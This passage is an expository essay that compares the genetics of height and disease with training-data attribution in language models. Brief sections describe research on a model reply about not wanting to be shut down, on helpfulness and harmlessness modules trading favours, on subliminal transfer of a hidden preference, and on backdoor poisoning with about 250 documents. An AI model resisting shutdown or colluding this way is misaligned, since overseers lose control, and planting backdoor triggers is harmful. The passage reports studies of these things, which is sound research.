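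The first three scans for height covered more than 50,000 people and found 54 locations, which together explained about 5% of the variation. *Predicting Physical Appearance from DNA Data* calls this result very discouraging. Larger studies found far more locations. Yengo and colleagues re-analysed three earlier studies and parts of their own data to see how the number of locations found grows with sample size. The table gives their results for people of mostly European ancestry.

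| People (maximum) | Variants found | Share of the genome close to one of them |
|---|---|---|
| 130,010 | 240 | 0.5% |
| 241,724 | 633 | 1.4% |
| 695,648 | 2,794 | 5.8% |
| 1,632,839 | 4,867 | 9.7% |
| 2,502,262 | 7,020 | 13.6% |
| 4,080,687 | 9,863 | 18.4% |

Adding people of other ancestries brought the sample to 5.4 million and the number of variants associated with height to 12,111. Together, these variants explain about 40% of the variance in height among Europeans.

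The count keeps rising because larger studies can detect variants with smaller effects. A variant with frequency p that changes height by β standard deviations per copy explains a share 2p(1 − p)β² of the variance. For a common variant with p = 0.5 and β = 0.01 (less than a millimetre), that share is 0.005%. The variant's chi-squared statistic grows by about 0.00005 for each person in the study, so it takes around 600,000 people to reach the genome-wide threshold of 30, and a study of 130,000 would nearly always miss the variant.

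The number of variants was still growing almost in proportion to the sample, but other measures had begun to level off. New variants were increasingly found close to old ones, with as many as 25 separate signals around a single gene, *ACAN*. Increasing the sample from 2.5 to 4 million Europeans added 2,843 variants but less than 2.7 percentage points of predictive accuracy. The 12,111 variants fall into 7,209 regions that cover about 21% of the genome, and these regions account for practically all the heritability that common variants can explain in Europeans. Regions around randomly chosen variants with similar properties accounted for only about 27% of that heritability.

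The estimate of 100,000 comes from a different kind of analysis, in which Boyle and colleagues modelled all common variants, significant or not, as a mixture of variants that are associated with height and variants that are not. They estimated that 62% have a real association with height, mostly because they are correlated with a nearby causal variant, and that about 3.8% are causal. The median variant is associated with a height difference of 0.14 mm, a tenth of the figure for variants that pass the genome-wide threshold.

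Small, consistent errors could inflate this estimate, which used data from the GIANT consortium. Ancestry bias in GIANT's data misled the studies of selection on height. Boyle and colleagues got similar results from a smaller family study. That design should have removed the bias, but some family estimates for height published in those years also contained it. The exact figure is uncertain, but researchers later found thousands more variants, so it is hard to doubt that the true number is very large.

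### Core genes and their critics

Boyle and colleagues thought the large number of causes needed explaining. If a disease works through a few biological pathways, the variants that affect it should cluster near the genes in those pathways, yet they are spread widely. One estimate is that 71–100% of million-letter stretches of DNA contribute to the heritability of schizophrenia. Genes with obviously relevant functions, such as moving calcium through nerve cells, contributed somewhat more than their share, but the category that contributed most in total was "protein binding", because it was the largest.

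Their proposed explanation, the omnigenic model, is that a modest number of "core" genes affect the disease directly, while "peripheral" genes affect it only by changing how the core genes work. Genes regulate each other through dense networks, so almost any gene active in the relevant tissue is only a few steps from a core gene. Suppose that 100 core genes each explain 0.1% of a trait's variance and 10,000 peripheral genes each explain 0.004%. Each core gene then explains 25 times as much variance as a peripheral one, but the peripheral genes together explain 40% of the variance and the core genes only 10%.

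Wray, Wijmenga and colleagues (2018), in *Common Disease Is More Complex Than Implied by the Core Gene Omnigenic Model*, accept that huge numbers of variants matter but doubt that the core genes are few. Healthy people typically have about 100 mutations that disable a gene, which suggests that the body has many back-up systems. A disease might therefore have so many core genes that distinguishing them from other genes stops being useful. Wray and colleagues also consider the word "omnigenic" unnecessary because it describes the same pattern as Fisher's infinitesimal model. They warn against dismissing genes with small effects, since many approved drugs act on targets linked to common variants.

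Later studies support parts of the model. *Exploring the omnigenic architecture of selected complex traits* found that peripheral genes commonly act together on core genes, but it did not estimate the size of these effects, so it doesn't show how much heritability they explain. *GWAS of three molecular traits highlights core genes and pathways* found that even the level of urate, a single chemical, can be hugely polygenic. This counts against the idea that diseases are polygenic only because each combines several simpler traits.

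Some conditions do have one main cause. Huntington's disease occurs only in people with an expanded stretch of DNA in the gene *HTT*. But other genes influence when symptoms begin, and Wray and colleagues note that genome-wide scans of age at onset have found useful leads.

Rare variants with large effects have been harder to find for common diseases. Sequencing the protein-coding DNA of 4,877 people with schizophrenia identified no single gene with an excess of rare variants. Wray and colleagues suggest that such variants often cause a more severe condition that begins earlier and gets a different diagnosis. Rarity also makes them hard to detect. For a disease that affects 1% of people, a variant with a frequency of 0.1% must nearly triple the odds of disease to be as detectable as a variant with a frequency of 50% that raises the odds by 10%.

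### Power laws in a language model

Grosse and colleagues scored the influence of more than 5 million training passages for several queries on the 52-billion-parameter model. For most queries, the top 500 scores followed a power law, in which the density of scores around a value x is proportional to x^−α. For the reply about not wanting to be shut down, α was 2.28, so doubling the score threshold leaves about 41% as many passages above it. A bell curve would fall much faster. When α is below 3, the fitted distribution has an infinite standard deviation, and a longer search can be expected to keep finding passages that far outscore earlier ones.

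They also added up the positive scores for a 22-billion-parameter model. The top 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total, depending on the query. In a scan of 5 million passages, the top 1% is 50,000 passages, so even 52% is far from a case where a reply depends on a handful of documents.

Grosse and colleagues call this a very crude measure because it ignores negative scores. Suppose a million passages have no real effect, but noise gives half a score of +1 and the other half −1. Another 10,000 passages each have a real score of +50. The noise cancels out in the full total, so the 10,000 passages account for all the influence. But among the positive scores, the noise adds up to 500,000, the same as the real effects, so the 10,000 passages seem to account for only half. Grosse and colleagues therefore suspect that influence is more concentrated than their percentages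 indicate.

The absolute size of the scores is more informative. A score of 1 means that adding one copy of the passage would raise the log-probability of the whole reply by 1, making the reply about 2.7 times as likely. For the eight queries that Grosse and colleagues plotted for the largest model, no passage scored above 1, and scores above 0.1 were rare. If a reply has a log-probability of −100, adding one copy of a passage that scores 0.1 would raise it only to −99.9. They concluded that these replies came from the combined effect of many examples.

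Single passages sometimes had larger effects in smaller models. One query asked the model whether its "helpfulness" and "harmlessness" modules should trade favours. The passage that Grosse and colleagues present for the 810-million-parameter model scored 0.681, enough to nearly double the probability of the reply. The top passage for the 52-billion-parameter model scored 0.126, enough to raise the probability of its reply by about 13%.

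### Facts and sums

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, asked whether the spread of influence depends on the task. They used two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and scored 5 million documents of 512 tokens each for their influence on the models' replies. For each model they used 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 simple mathematical problems, such as (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line, which the model solved step by step. They divided each score by the information content of the reply to compare long replies with short ones.

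Individual documents usually had less influence on the mathematical replies than on the factual ones. A document that supported one slope calculation tended to support others with different numbers, whereas most factual questions depended on different documents. The answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one, compared with 7.4% and 0% of the mathematical questions. The most influential documents for slope calculations often contained the formula or code that applied it.

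In the 35-billion-parameter model, the top documents held a larger share of the positive influence for mathematical questions than for factual ones, so we can't simply conclude that reasoning is "more polygenic" than recalling facts. The share can be larger even when each top document has less influence on the mathematical reply. Suppose the top 100 documents supply 8 of a factual reply's total influence of 40, and 3 of a mathematical reply's total of 10. Their share is then 20% for the factual reply and 30% for the mathematical one.

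Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model may need to encounter a fact many times to memorise it, which would spread the influence over more documents. They also say the difference may be noise. For the mathematical question with the most concentrated influence, the top document was unrelated to the question.

The 5 million documents were also only a sample of the training data. If the mathematical replies depended on a few rare documents, the sample would probably have missed them, and the remaining influence would look weak and diffuse. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely. The top documents were clearly relevant, and the sample contained the answers to many of the intermediate steps, but the documents with those answers didn't score highly. Questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning also mostly didn't show the same shared pattern of influence. These are good reasons, but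 only a search of the full training set could rule out the possibility.

### Two hundred photographs

In the datamodels experiment, Ilyas and colleagues defined a test photograph's "data support" as the smallest set of training images whose removal makes newly trained models misclassify the photograph on average. They could not try every possible set, so they removed the images with the largest datamodel coefficients, retrained, and estimated how many removals were needed.

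Ilyas and colleagues report that for half of the test photographs in CIFAR-10, removing fewer than 200 chosen training images, or 0.4% of the training set, is enough to flip the prediction. In their more detailed results, from 300 test photographs, removing 250 or fewer was enough for half of the photographs, and removing fewer than 40 was enough for a fifth. These numbers are upper limits, since a smaller set might also have worked, and the researchers confirmed them for more than 90% of the photographs by retraining.

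A prediction that flips when 200 images are removed depends on more than those 200, just as an election won by 200 votes depends on more than 200 voters. Suppose the correct category leads by a margin of 1, and the 200 most helpful images contribute 0.005 each. If the effects add up, removing all 200 eliminates the lead, even though thousands of other images also contribute to it. With a margin of 2, it would take at least 400. Data support, the smallest number of removals that flips a prediction, therefore measures how fragile the prediction is. It can be small because the margin is small or a few images have large effects.

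Mislabelling training images had a much stronger effect than removing them. For half of the test photographs, mislabelling 35 chosen training images was enough to change the model's answer. Mislabelling an image takes away its support for the correct answer, as removing it would, and also adds support for a wrong one.

### Owls and backdoors

Two results from 2025 lie near opposite ends of the range. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues gave a language model a preference for owls and had it generate lists of numbers. After they fine-tuned a copy of the original model on those lists, which never mentioned owls, the copy named owls as its favourite animal much more often. The effect largely disappeared when the two models had different base models. Cloud and colleagues also proved that if two models start from the same parameters, a small enough step of training one on the other's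 outputs can't move it away from the other model, whatever the outputs are about.

To explain the transfer, Zur and colleagues (2025) proposed that some numbers are entangled with the word "owl" in the model's output layer, so that making one more likely also makes the other more likely. Schrodi and colleagues (2025) found that the transfer didn't require this entanglement. It depended mostly on a small share of tokens, where models with different preferences would have chosen different numbers. Excluding those tokens from training removed most of the effect.

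None of the training examples are about owls, although thousands of them may have contributed to the preference. The answer also depends on whether one counts lists or tokens, because the influence could be spread over many lists but concentrated in a few tokens within each.

Data poisoning is closer to a rare variant with a large effect. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models on data that included documents teaching them to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. About 250 of these documents were enough for models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest model trained on over 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. The attack's success therefore depended much more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the data. This is probably because the phrase appeared almost nowhere else, so the ordinary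 text did little to train the model to respond to it differently. Most behaviours, such as politeness, aren't tied to a distinctive cue like this, so the figure of 250 can't be applied to them.

### Why the counts differ

As height studies grew from 130,000 to 4 million people, they found more variants because they had the statistical power to detect smaller effects, not because height had come to depend on more variants. The count also depends on the method. A 2014 height study originally reported 697 associations, but Yengo and colleagues found 633 when they re-analysed its results with their own procedure.

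Geneticists share a threshold, but attribution researchers don't, so "the influential documents" may mean the top ten, the top 500 or the top 1%. With a cut-off of 0.1, most of the replies that Grosse and colleagues studied would have few or no influential passages, while a lower cut-off could give thousands. Noise can wrongly add documents to any of these lists, and retraining the model may change which documents are on them.

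A search of only part of the training data can miss all of a small set of causes. If a researcher scans one document in every thousand, and a behaviour depends on ten documents, there is a 99% chance that the scan includes none of them. If the behaviour depends on a million documents, the scan would include about a thousand of them. Partial scans are therefore much better for studying influence spread across many documents than for ruling out influence concentrated in a few.

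Extrapolating from a partial search is also risky. Yengo and colleagues recall a prediction that just over 3 million people would be enough to find 6,000 to 7,000 variants explaining more than 90% of the common-variant heritability of height. In practice, about 10,000 variants explained 80–90% of it. They think the main reason was a wrong assumption about the distribution of effect sizes. Grosse and colleagues also extrapolated, using their fitted power laws to estimate that a scan of about 5 million passages would usually find as many highly influential ones as a keyword-based search had. Their estimate depends on those power laws continuing to hold.

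Identifying broad categories of causes takes much less data than listing every cause. For height, Yengo and colleagues found the same main groups of biologically related genes with about 250,000 people as with millions. Similarly, Ruis and colleagues found that documents from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer websites, appeared in the top portions of the rankings for mathematical questions about ten times as often as chance would predict. A partial scan of the training data can support a conclusion about sources even if it misses most of the individual documents that matter.

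### Large effects and specific effects

Two tests can rank causes differently even when both have plenty of data. *Specificity, length and luck drive gene rankings in association studies* (Spence, Mostafavi and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary genome-wide scans with "burden tests" for 209 traits. A burden test pools the rare variants that disable a gene and checks whether people who carry any of them differ in the trait. Only 26% of the genes that the burden tests identified (480 of 1,852) were in the top regions from the scans. For height, the gene *NPR2* ranked second in the burden test but was in the scan's 243rd-ranked region. The region around *HHIP* ranked third in the scan but had essentially no burden signal.

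To explain this, Spence and colleagues separate two meanings of "important". Let γₜ be the effect on trait *t* of disabling a gene, and let trait 1 be the one under study. Then

importance = γ₁²

specificity = γ₁² / Σₜ γₜ²

where the sum covers all traits that affect survival or reproduction, measured in suitable units. A gene that shortens bones and does little else is specific to height. One that disrupts many organs may affect height more but be less specific to it.

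A burden test's signal strength is proportional to γ₁² × p(1 − p), where p is the combined frequency of the disabling variants. Natural selection keeps those variants rarer when they do more harm overall. In Spence and colleagues' model, p(1 − p) is proportional to L / Σₜ γₜ², where L is the number of positions at which a mutation could disable the gene. Multiplying the two gives L times the specificity, so the test favours long, specific genes over those with the largest effects. For instance, a gene with an importance of 4 and a total effect of 40 has a specificity of 0.1, so it would rank below an equally long gene with an importance of 1 and a total effect of 2, whose specificity is 0.5.

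Ordinary scans instead favour *variants* specific to one trait. For example, a variant may change a gene's activity only in growing bone, and so be specific to height even though the gene affects many organs. Chance also strongly affects which variants a scan detects, because random changes in frequency over the generations have made some variants much more common than others with the same effects, and common variants are easier to detect.

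The same distinction applies to documents. Suppose that document A has an influence of 5 on each of 100 queries, while document B has an influence of 2 on one query and 0.2 on the other 99. For that one query, A's importance is 5², or 25, and B's is 2², or 4. But A's specificity is 25/2,500, or 0.01, and B's is 4/7.96, or about 0.5. Ranking by raw influence puts A first, whereas TrackStar's correction for what the queries share tends to favour documents like B.

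Nothing like natural selection makes broadly influential documents rare, so in attribution the difference comes from the researcher's choice of score instead. Gene length has a closer counterpart in document length, because a longer document has more tokens that can contribute to its score. Ruis and colleagues avoided that problem by making all their documents the same length. Which ranking is better depends on the purpose. Documents like A help explain how a model learned to calculate slopes, while documents like B are needed to trace a single false claim.

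## Do the effects of training examples add up?

Removing two documents with attribution scores of 3 and 5 would have a total effect of 8 only if each document has the same effect whatever else is in the training set. When a document's effect depends on which others are present, the documents interact. Geneticists call this epistasis when it happens between genes. In *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026) prove that a method can't represent interactions if it computes one fixed score per example and adds the scores up. Influence functions, TracIn, TRAK and MAGIC all have this limit when researchers use them that way.

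### Two documents out of three

Suppose a model gives a certain reply only if its training set contains at least two of three near-duplicate documents. Let zⱼ be 1 if document *j* is in the training set and 0 if not, and let f be 1 if the model gives the reply. Then

f = z₁z₂ + z₁z₃ + z₂z₃ − 2z₁z₂z₃

Every term is a product, so no document does anything on its own.

With all three present, f is 1. Removing any one of them leaves two, which is enough, so each leave-one-out effect is 0. Removing two of them makes the reply disappear, although the sum of their effects predicts no change.

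Suppose researchers train many models and include each document with probability ½. Document 1 makes a difference only when exactly one of the other two is present, which happens half the time, so its average effect is 0.5. The other two documents have the same average effect, and the best linear datamodel is −0.25 + 0.5(z₁ + z₂ + z₃).

| Documents present | Share of models | Actual f | Linear prediction |
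|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/8 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 3/8 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 3/8 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 1 | 1.25 |

The prediction is always off by 0.25, so the mean squared error is 0.0625. Half the models give the reply, so the variance of f is 0.25, and the linear model explains 1 − 0.0625/0.25 = 75% of it. Someone who saw only the 75% might well conclude that the documents mostly act separately.

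The result also depends on how much of the data each model gets. If each document is present with probability t, its average effect is 2t(1 − t). This gives a leave-one-out effect of 0 (at t = 1) and two measures from game theory, a Banzhaf value of 0.5 (at t = ½) and a Shapley value of 1/3 (the average over all t). Heidari and colleagues show that these three measures can always be computed from a single curve like this one. At t = 0.9, the average effect is 0.18 and the linear model explains only 32% of the variance, although the way the documents combine has not changed.

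### Where the interactions go

Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, show in general what a linear datamodel keeps and what it loses. Let p be the probability of including each document, and rescale every zⱼ to have mean 0 and variance 1:

uⱼ = (zⱼ − p) / √(p(1 − p))

Any outcome, averaged over training randomness, then equals

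f = c₀ + Σⱼ cⱼuⱼ + Σⱼ﹤ₖ cⱼₖuⱼuₖ + …

with one term for every subset of the documents. Because researchers include each document independently, the terms are uncorrelated, and each adds the square of its coefficient to the variance of f.

The best linear datamodel keeps the constant and the single-document terms. It can't do anything about the rest, because no combination of single-document terms is correlated with a pair or a triple. Its mean squared error is therefore the sum of the squares of all the higher coefficients:

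error = Σ c_S², over all subsets S with two or more documents

For the three documents with p = ½, each uⱼ is +1 or −1, and

f = ½ + ¼(u₁ + u₂ + u₃) − ¼u₁u₂u₃

The single-document terms contribute 3/16 to the variance and the triple contributes 1/16, which gives the 75% again. The products have mostly turned into single-document terms because of the rescaling. For example, z₁z₂ equals ¼(1 + u₁)(1 + u₂), or ¼ + ¼u₁ + ¼u₂ + ¼u₁u₂, so two thirds of the variance from a pure pair interaction counts as the separate effects of the two documents. A good linear fit is therefore weak evidence about the mechanism. (Saunshi and colleagues can also estimate how good the fit would be without fitting a datamodel.)

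### When a group does far more than its members

Saunshi and colleagues use the same expansion to work out the effect of deleting a whole group of documents, I. If θⱼ is document *j*'s coefficient in the best linear datamodel, the average drop in f is

p Σⱼ θⱼ − Σ_S (−1)^|S| (p/(1 − p))^(|S|/2) c_S

The first sum runs over the documents in I, and the factor p is there because deleting a document changes only the training sets that contained it. The second sum runs over all subsets S of I with two or more documents, and |S| is the number of documents in S.

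With p = ½, the second sum is zero for two of our three documents, so adding their separate effects gives the correct drop of 0.5. Adding the effects of all three gives 0.75, but the true drop is 0.5, because only half the models gave the reply in the first place.

When p is large, the second sum can become very large. At p = 0.9, c_S is multiplied by 3 for each document in S, or by 59,049 for a set of ten. Saunshi and colleagues prove that the gap can grow exponentially with the size of the group, using a behaviour that appears when more than half of a set of related documents are present. Suppose there are 21 such documents and p is 0.9. One document matters only if exactly ten of the other 20 are present, which has a probability of about 0.000006. Adding the separate effects of 11 documents predicts that deleting them lowers the behaviour's probability by about 0.00006 on average. But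 deleting them leaves at most ten, so the behaviour goes from almost certain to impossible.

Saunshi and colleagues note that real datamodels don't seem to behave like this. When Ilyas and colleagues deleted more and more images in the original datamodels experiment, the effect grew in proportion to the number deleted, or more slowly. This may be because they measured a margin rather than a probability.

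### Why genetic variance can look additive

Geneticists have argued about additivity since the time of Fisher and Sewall Wright, another founder of population genetics. Biologists know that genes work in networks and pathways, so interactions should be widespread, yet most of the genetic variance in populations looks additive. Brandes and colleagues reconcile these findings by separating two meanings of epistasis. Variants can interact at the molecular level (biological epistasis) without making the trait deviate much from a linear model across a population (statistical epistasis). Likewise, the three documents interact in how they affect a model, but their effects are mostly linear across models.

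Hill, Goddard and Visscher (2008), in *Data and Theory Point to Mainly Additive Genetic Variance for Complex Traits*, calculated how much of the genetic variance would be additive under several kinds of gene action. The additive share depends heavily on how common the variants are. The last column of the table shows the results when most variants are either rare or nearly universal, as theory predicts for mutations that don't affect fitness.

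| Gene action | Additive share, all variants at 50% | Additive share, mostly extreme frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| One copy of a variant works as well as two | 67% | 80% |
| Each of two genes reverses the other's effect | 0% | 92% |
| One working copy of either of two genes is enough | 27% | 75% |
| One working copy of any of 100 genes is enough | 0% | 0% |

The second row shows the reason most clearly. Suppose variant B makes people taller if they carry variant C and shorter by the same amount if they don't. If half the population carries C, B has no average effect. If nearly everyone carries C, B makes nearly everyone taller, and the interaction is very hard to detect.

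The last two rows have an exact counterpart in training data. Suppose any one of k duplicate documents is enough to produce a behaviour, and p is ½. The linear share of the variance is then k/(2ᵏ − 1), or 67% for two documents, 43% for three and about 1% for ten. Hill and colleagues' formula for L genes, 2L/(2²ᴸ − 1), is the same with k = 2L, because a person has two copies of each gene. With ten duplicates, though, all but one in 1,024 models would show the behaviour, so there would be little variance to explain.

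Hill and colleagues' argument depends on extreme variant frequencies, so it doesn't carry over to datamodels as a whole. Researchers usually set p themselves, often at ½, where the additive shares in the table are lowest. If datamodels fit well, there must be another reason.

### Evidence from twins, and the critics

Hill and colleagues also compared identical and non-identical twins. Identical twins share all their genetic effects, including interactions, while non-identical twins share on average half of the additive effects but only a quarter or less of the interaction effects. If effects add up and the twins' shared environment doesn't matter, the correlation between identical twins should be twice that between non-identical twins. Across 86 traits in Australian twins, the average correlation was 0.58 for identical twins and 0.29 for non-identical twins.

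Other causes could also produce this ratio. Suppose additive effects account for 40% of a trait's variance, dominance (interaction between a person's two copies of a gene) for 20% and shared environment for 10%. The correlations would be 0.70 for identical twins and 0.20 + 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.35 for non-identical twins, a ratio of exactly two. Hill and colleagues consider it possible but unlikely that such influences cancel out exactly.

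*The genetics of infectious disease susceptibility* calls the claim that genetic effects are additive controversial, partly because genome-wide scans had traced only a fraction of the additive variance to particular variants. Brandes and colleagues regard a 2015 meta-analysis of nearly all twin studies as strong support for additivity, but they still list the question as an open problem and complain that researchers commonly take the additive model for granted.

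*Dominance is common in mammals and is associated with trans-acting gene expression* reports measurements of 584 traits in pigs, rats and mice. In the 425 traits where dominance explained more than 5% of the variance, it made up on average about a quarter of the genetic variance. Leaving out the other traits raises that average. The animals also came from crosses, where variants tend to have intermediate frequencies, and Hill and colleagues' theory predicts more non-additive variance in such populations. The result is a good reason not to assume additivity everywhere, but it doesn't contradict their explanation.

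### Liability and margins

Whether effects add up can also depend on the scale of measurement. People either have a disease or don't, but geneticists often assume an underlying "liability" that varies continuously, with disease occurring above a threshold. Suppose 1% of people with neither of two variants have a disease, and each variant raises liability by half a standard deviation. The risk is then about 3.4% with one variant and 9.2% with both. The first variant adds 2.4 percentage points and the second adds 5.8, so they appear to interact even though their effects on liability add up. For traits that aren't continuous, Hill and colleagues accepted only twin studies that reported correlations on a liability scale, so their evidence for additivity in these traits applies to liability rather than risk.

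Log-odds serve a similar purpose for models. If a model gives a reply with probability q, the log-odds are log(q/(1 − q)), which have no upper or lower limit. Suppose they are −4 without any of four documents, and each document adds 2. The probability is then 98.2% with all four, 88.1% with three and 1.8% with none. Removing one document from the four lowers the probability by about 10 percentage points. Adding up four such drops predicts a fall of about 40 points, but removing all four documents lowers it by 96. The changes in log-odds add up exactly, because removing one document lowers them by 2 and removing all four lowers them by 8. Researchers can predict the change in log-odds and then convert the result back into a probability.

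Saunshi and colleagues prove that this works whenever the probability is an S-shaped (logistic) function of the number of related examples. They suggest that this result may help explain why datamodels fit so well, since the margin Ilyas and colleagues use is closely related to the log-odds. Attribution researchers can read a margin directly from the model, while geneticists have to infer liability from who gets sick.

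Changing the scale doesn't make the effects of the three documents more additive. f takes only two values, so replacing 0 and 1 with any other two numbers leaves the linear share at 75%. Rescaling can remove an interaction only if the extra documents still have some effect on the new scale, such as making the model more confident.

### Choosing an influential group

Summed scores can still be useful for ranking groups. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, removed groups containing 0.25% to 25% of the training data and retrained logistic regression models. They used five datasets, with 1,700 groups in each, and chose many of the groups so that their members were alike. The rank correlation between the summed influence and the actual effect ranged from 0.89 to 0.99, but the sums usually underestimated the size of the effect,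 sometimes by a lot. Koh and colleagues also constructed cases where the relationship does not hold, so the high correlations must partly reflect properties of real datasets.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, studied a harder problem, which is to find the group of a given size whose removal changes the model most. In linear regression, they calculated the effect of removing all c copies of a data point, relative to removing just one:

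c(1 − h) / (1 − ch)

Here h is the point's leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the point affects the model's prediction for that same point. With five copies, removing all five has nine times the effect of removing one if the leverage is 0.1, and 81 times the effect if it is 0.19. A cluster of similar examples can therefore be the most influential group even if each of its members ranks low. Conversely, the two examples with the largest separate effects can have a smaller effect together than one of them has alone.

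One remedy is to remove the top example, refit the model, rescore the remaining examples and repeat. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, which included a small neural network, this worked better than picking the top examples from a single ranking. But the procedure can't undo a bad first choice, so it fails when the best single example isn't part of the best group. It would also fail on our three documents, because all three start with a score of zero and the procedure stops when no remaining example has a positive score.

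Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, instead add a correction for pairs. For a training set of N examples, they estimate the change in a model's loss when a group is removed as

(sum of separate effects) + (1/2N²) Σₐ,ᵦ κ(a, b)

where the sum runs over all pairs in the group, and κ is positive when two examples affect the loss in similar ways. When researchers add a group instead of removing it, the first part changes sign but the second doesn't. Removing a cluster of similar, helpful examples therefore does more harm than the separate effects suggest, while adding one does less good. The influence function made the same two errors with the four numbers in the earlier example.

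Heo and colleagues tested this on groups of similar examples in six combinations of dataset and model. Summed influence worked well in some combinations but was nearly useless in the harder ones, and the correction improved the rank correlation with retraining by up to 0.67. They also used the correction to choose 5% of a pool of about 270,000 examples for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B. Averaged over seven tasks, the model scored 66.9 with these examples, 63.0 with randomly chosen ones and 57.3 with those that had the highest separate scores. The highest-scoring examples probably did worse than random ones because many of them were redundant. The correction is still a local approximation, so it could easily miss a sudden threshold.

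Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, also try to avoid counting near-duplicates twice. They score a group of training examples by how much more uncertain the answer to a query would become without it. Their faster version picks examples one at a time and favours those that add information to the ones already chosen. This makes more sense for choosing what to train on, where one copy of a document may be enough, than for choosing what to delete, where any remaining copies could preserve the behaviour.

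Heidari and colleagues model interactions directly, by retraining on many subsets of the data. Their method represents the outcome as a combination of products, such as z₁z₂z₃, and needs far fewer parameters than a separate coefficient for every subset. They tested it on a reasoning task that required two facts, each available from three interchangeable groups of training examples. After 1,024 training runs, the linear datamodel's squared error was still 67% of the variance, compared with 7% for the best of their models. If the outcome were only right or wrong, and each group were present half the time, even the best possible linear fit would leave 60% of the variance unexplained. The outcome in the experiment was a log-probability, so the interaction remained even on a logarithmic scale.

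They had designed that task to contain strong interactions. When they fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, another language model, on examples about sports and music, the linear datamodel explained 58% of the variance in held-out results and a single model with interactions explained 67%. Including interactions gave small gains on a news classification task. Interactions between training examples can clearly matter a lot, but these results don't show how common strong interactions are in ordinary training data.

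The standard test of attribution methods may also hide the problem. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) compares predictions made by adding up attribution scores with the actual results of retraining on random subsets of the data. Hu and colleagues ask whether a method with a high LDS is better or just fits the assumption of additivity better. The compute needed for retraining also limits such tests, so *GRASP* (2026), which attributes behaviour to subsets of pretraining data, used a model with only 50 million parameters for its retraining tests.

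*Generalized Group Data Attribution* (Ley, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) proposes treating similar documents as one unit from the start. If our three documents form a single group, leaving out the group removes the reply, so the group's effect is 1, even though each document's separate effect is 0. This works only if researchers retrain the model, because the paper's faster version for influence functions still gives each group the sum of its members' scores. Researchers also have to put all three documents in the same group, which is easy for near-copies but much harder for documents that support the same behaviour in different words.

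## How much of a behaviour can attribution account for?

The first scans for height found variants that together explained about 5% of the variation between people, while studies of relatives put height's heritability at about 80%. In 2008 the journalist Brendan Maher called this gap "the case of the missing heritability" in *Nature*, and "missing heritability" became its usual name. A year later, Manolio and colleagues reviewed possible explanations in *Finding the missing heritability of complex diseases*. The missing variants might be too weak to detect or too rare for DNA chips to measure. Variants might also interact, or the studies of relatives might have overestimated heritability.

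Attribution researchers can similarly ask how much of a model's behaviour their scores explain when added together. They can't answer this from a long list of influential documents unless they also have a figure for the total.

### Measuring the total first

In *Common SNPs explain a large proportion of the heritability for human height* (2010), Yang and colleagues estimated how much of the variance in height common variants explain together, without identifying any more individual variants. They took 3,925 people who weren't closely related and used nearly 300,000 common variants to calculate how genetically similar each pair was. By chance, some pairs of strangers share slightly more DNA than others. The more strongly this genetic similarity is associated with similarity in height, the more of the variance the variants explain. Yang and colleagues put the total at about 45%. They used the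 same mixed model that corrects for ancestry, but their aim was to estimate σ², the strength of the resemblance, which is only a nuisance parameter in that correction.

Missing heritability has two parts. "Hiding heritability" is the gap between the heritability explained by the variants geneticists have identified and that explained by all the measured variants together. Larger studies should close this gap, and for height they nearly have. "Still-missing heritability" is the gap between the heritability explained by all the measured variants and the estimate from relatives. Brandes and colleagues point out that small samples can't explain this second gap, so at least one of the two estimation methods must be failing.

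Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*, looked for the still-missing heritability in the genome sequences of 347,630 people in UK Biobank. Sequencing let them include 40 million variants, with frequencies as low as 0.01%. They compared the results with estimates from 171,446 pairs of relatives, also in UK Biobank, so both used the same measurements. On average over 34 traits, the sequences captured about 88% of the heritability estimated from relatives. Common variants contributed 68 percentage points of this and rare variants 20.

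| Basis of the estimate for height | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Variants from the first three scans | 5% |
| All common variants together (Yang and colleagues) | 45% |
| 12,111 identified variants (Yengo and colleagues) | 40% |
| Genome sequences (Wainschtein and colleagues) | 71% |
| Relatives in UK Biobank (Wainschtein and colleagues) | 88% |

For height, the sequences captured 80% of the heritability estimated from relatives. The ratio ranged from 34% for telomere length to 129% for a liver enzyme, where the estimate from relatives was imprecise. For 15 traits with fairly precise estimates, the two methods didn't differ significantly. Wainschtein and colleagues list possible sources of the 12% that the sequences missed on average, including even rarer variants, large rearrangements of DNA that their sequencing detects poorly, and the roughly 8% of the genome absent from their reference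 map. Interactions may also have inflated the estimates from relatives.

Much of the heritability has still not been traced to individual variants. The variants the study identified explained, on average, 31% of the common-variant part and 11% of the rare-variant part. The study included only traits for which rare variants had a detectable effect, so its estimate of their average contribution may be too high.

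### The dispute over twins

Heritability estimates from twins are usually higher than those Wainschtein and colleagues got from other relatives, and they can be far higher than estimates from genome-wide data. In *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear*, the statistical geneticist Sasha Gusev gives the example of behavioural problems, whose estimated heritability is 6% from genome-wide data and 58% from twins.

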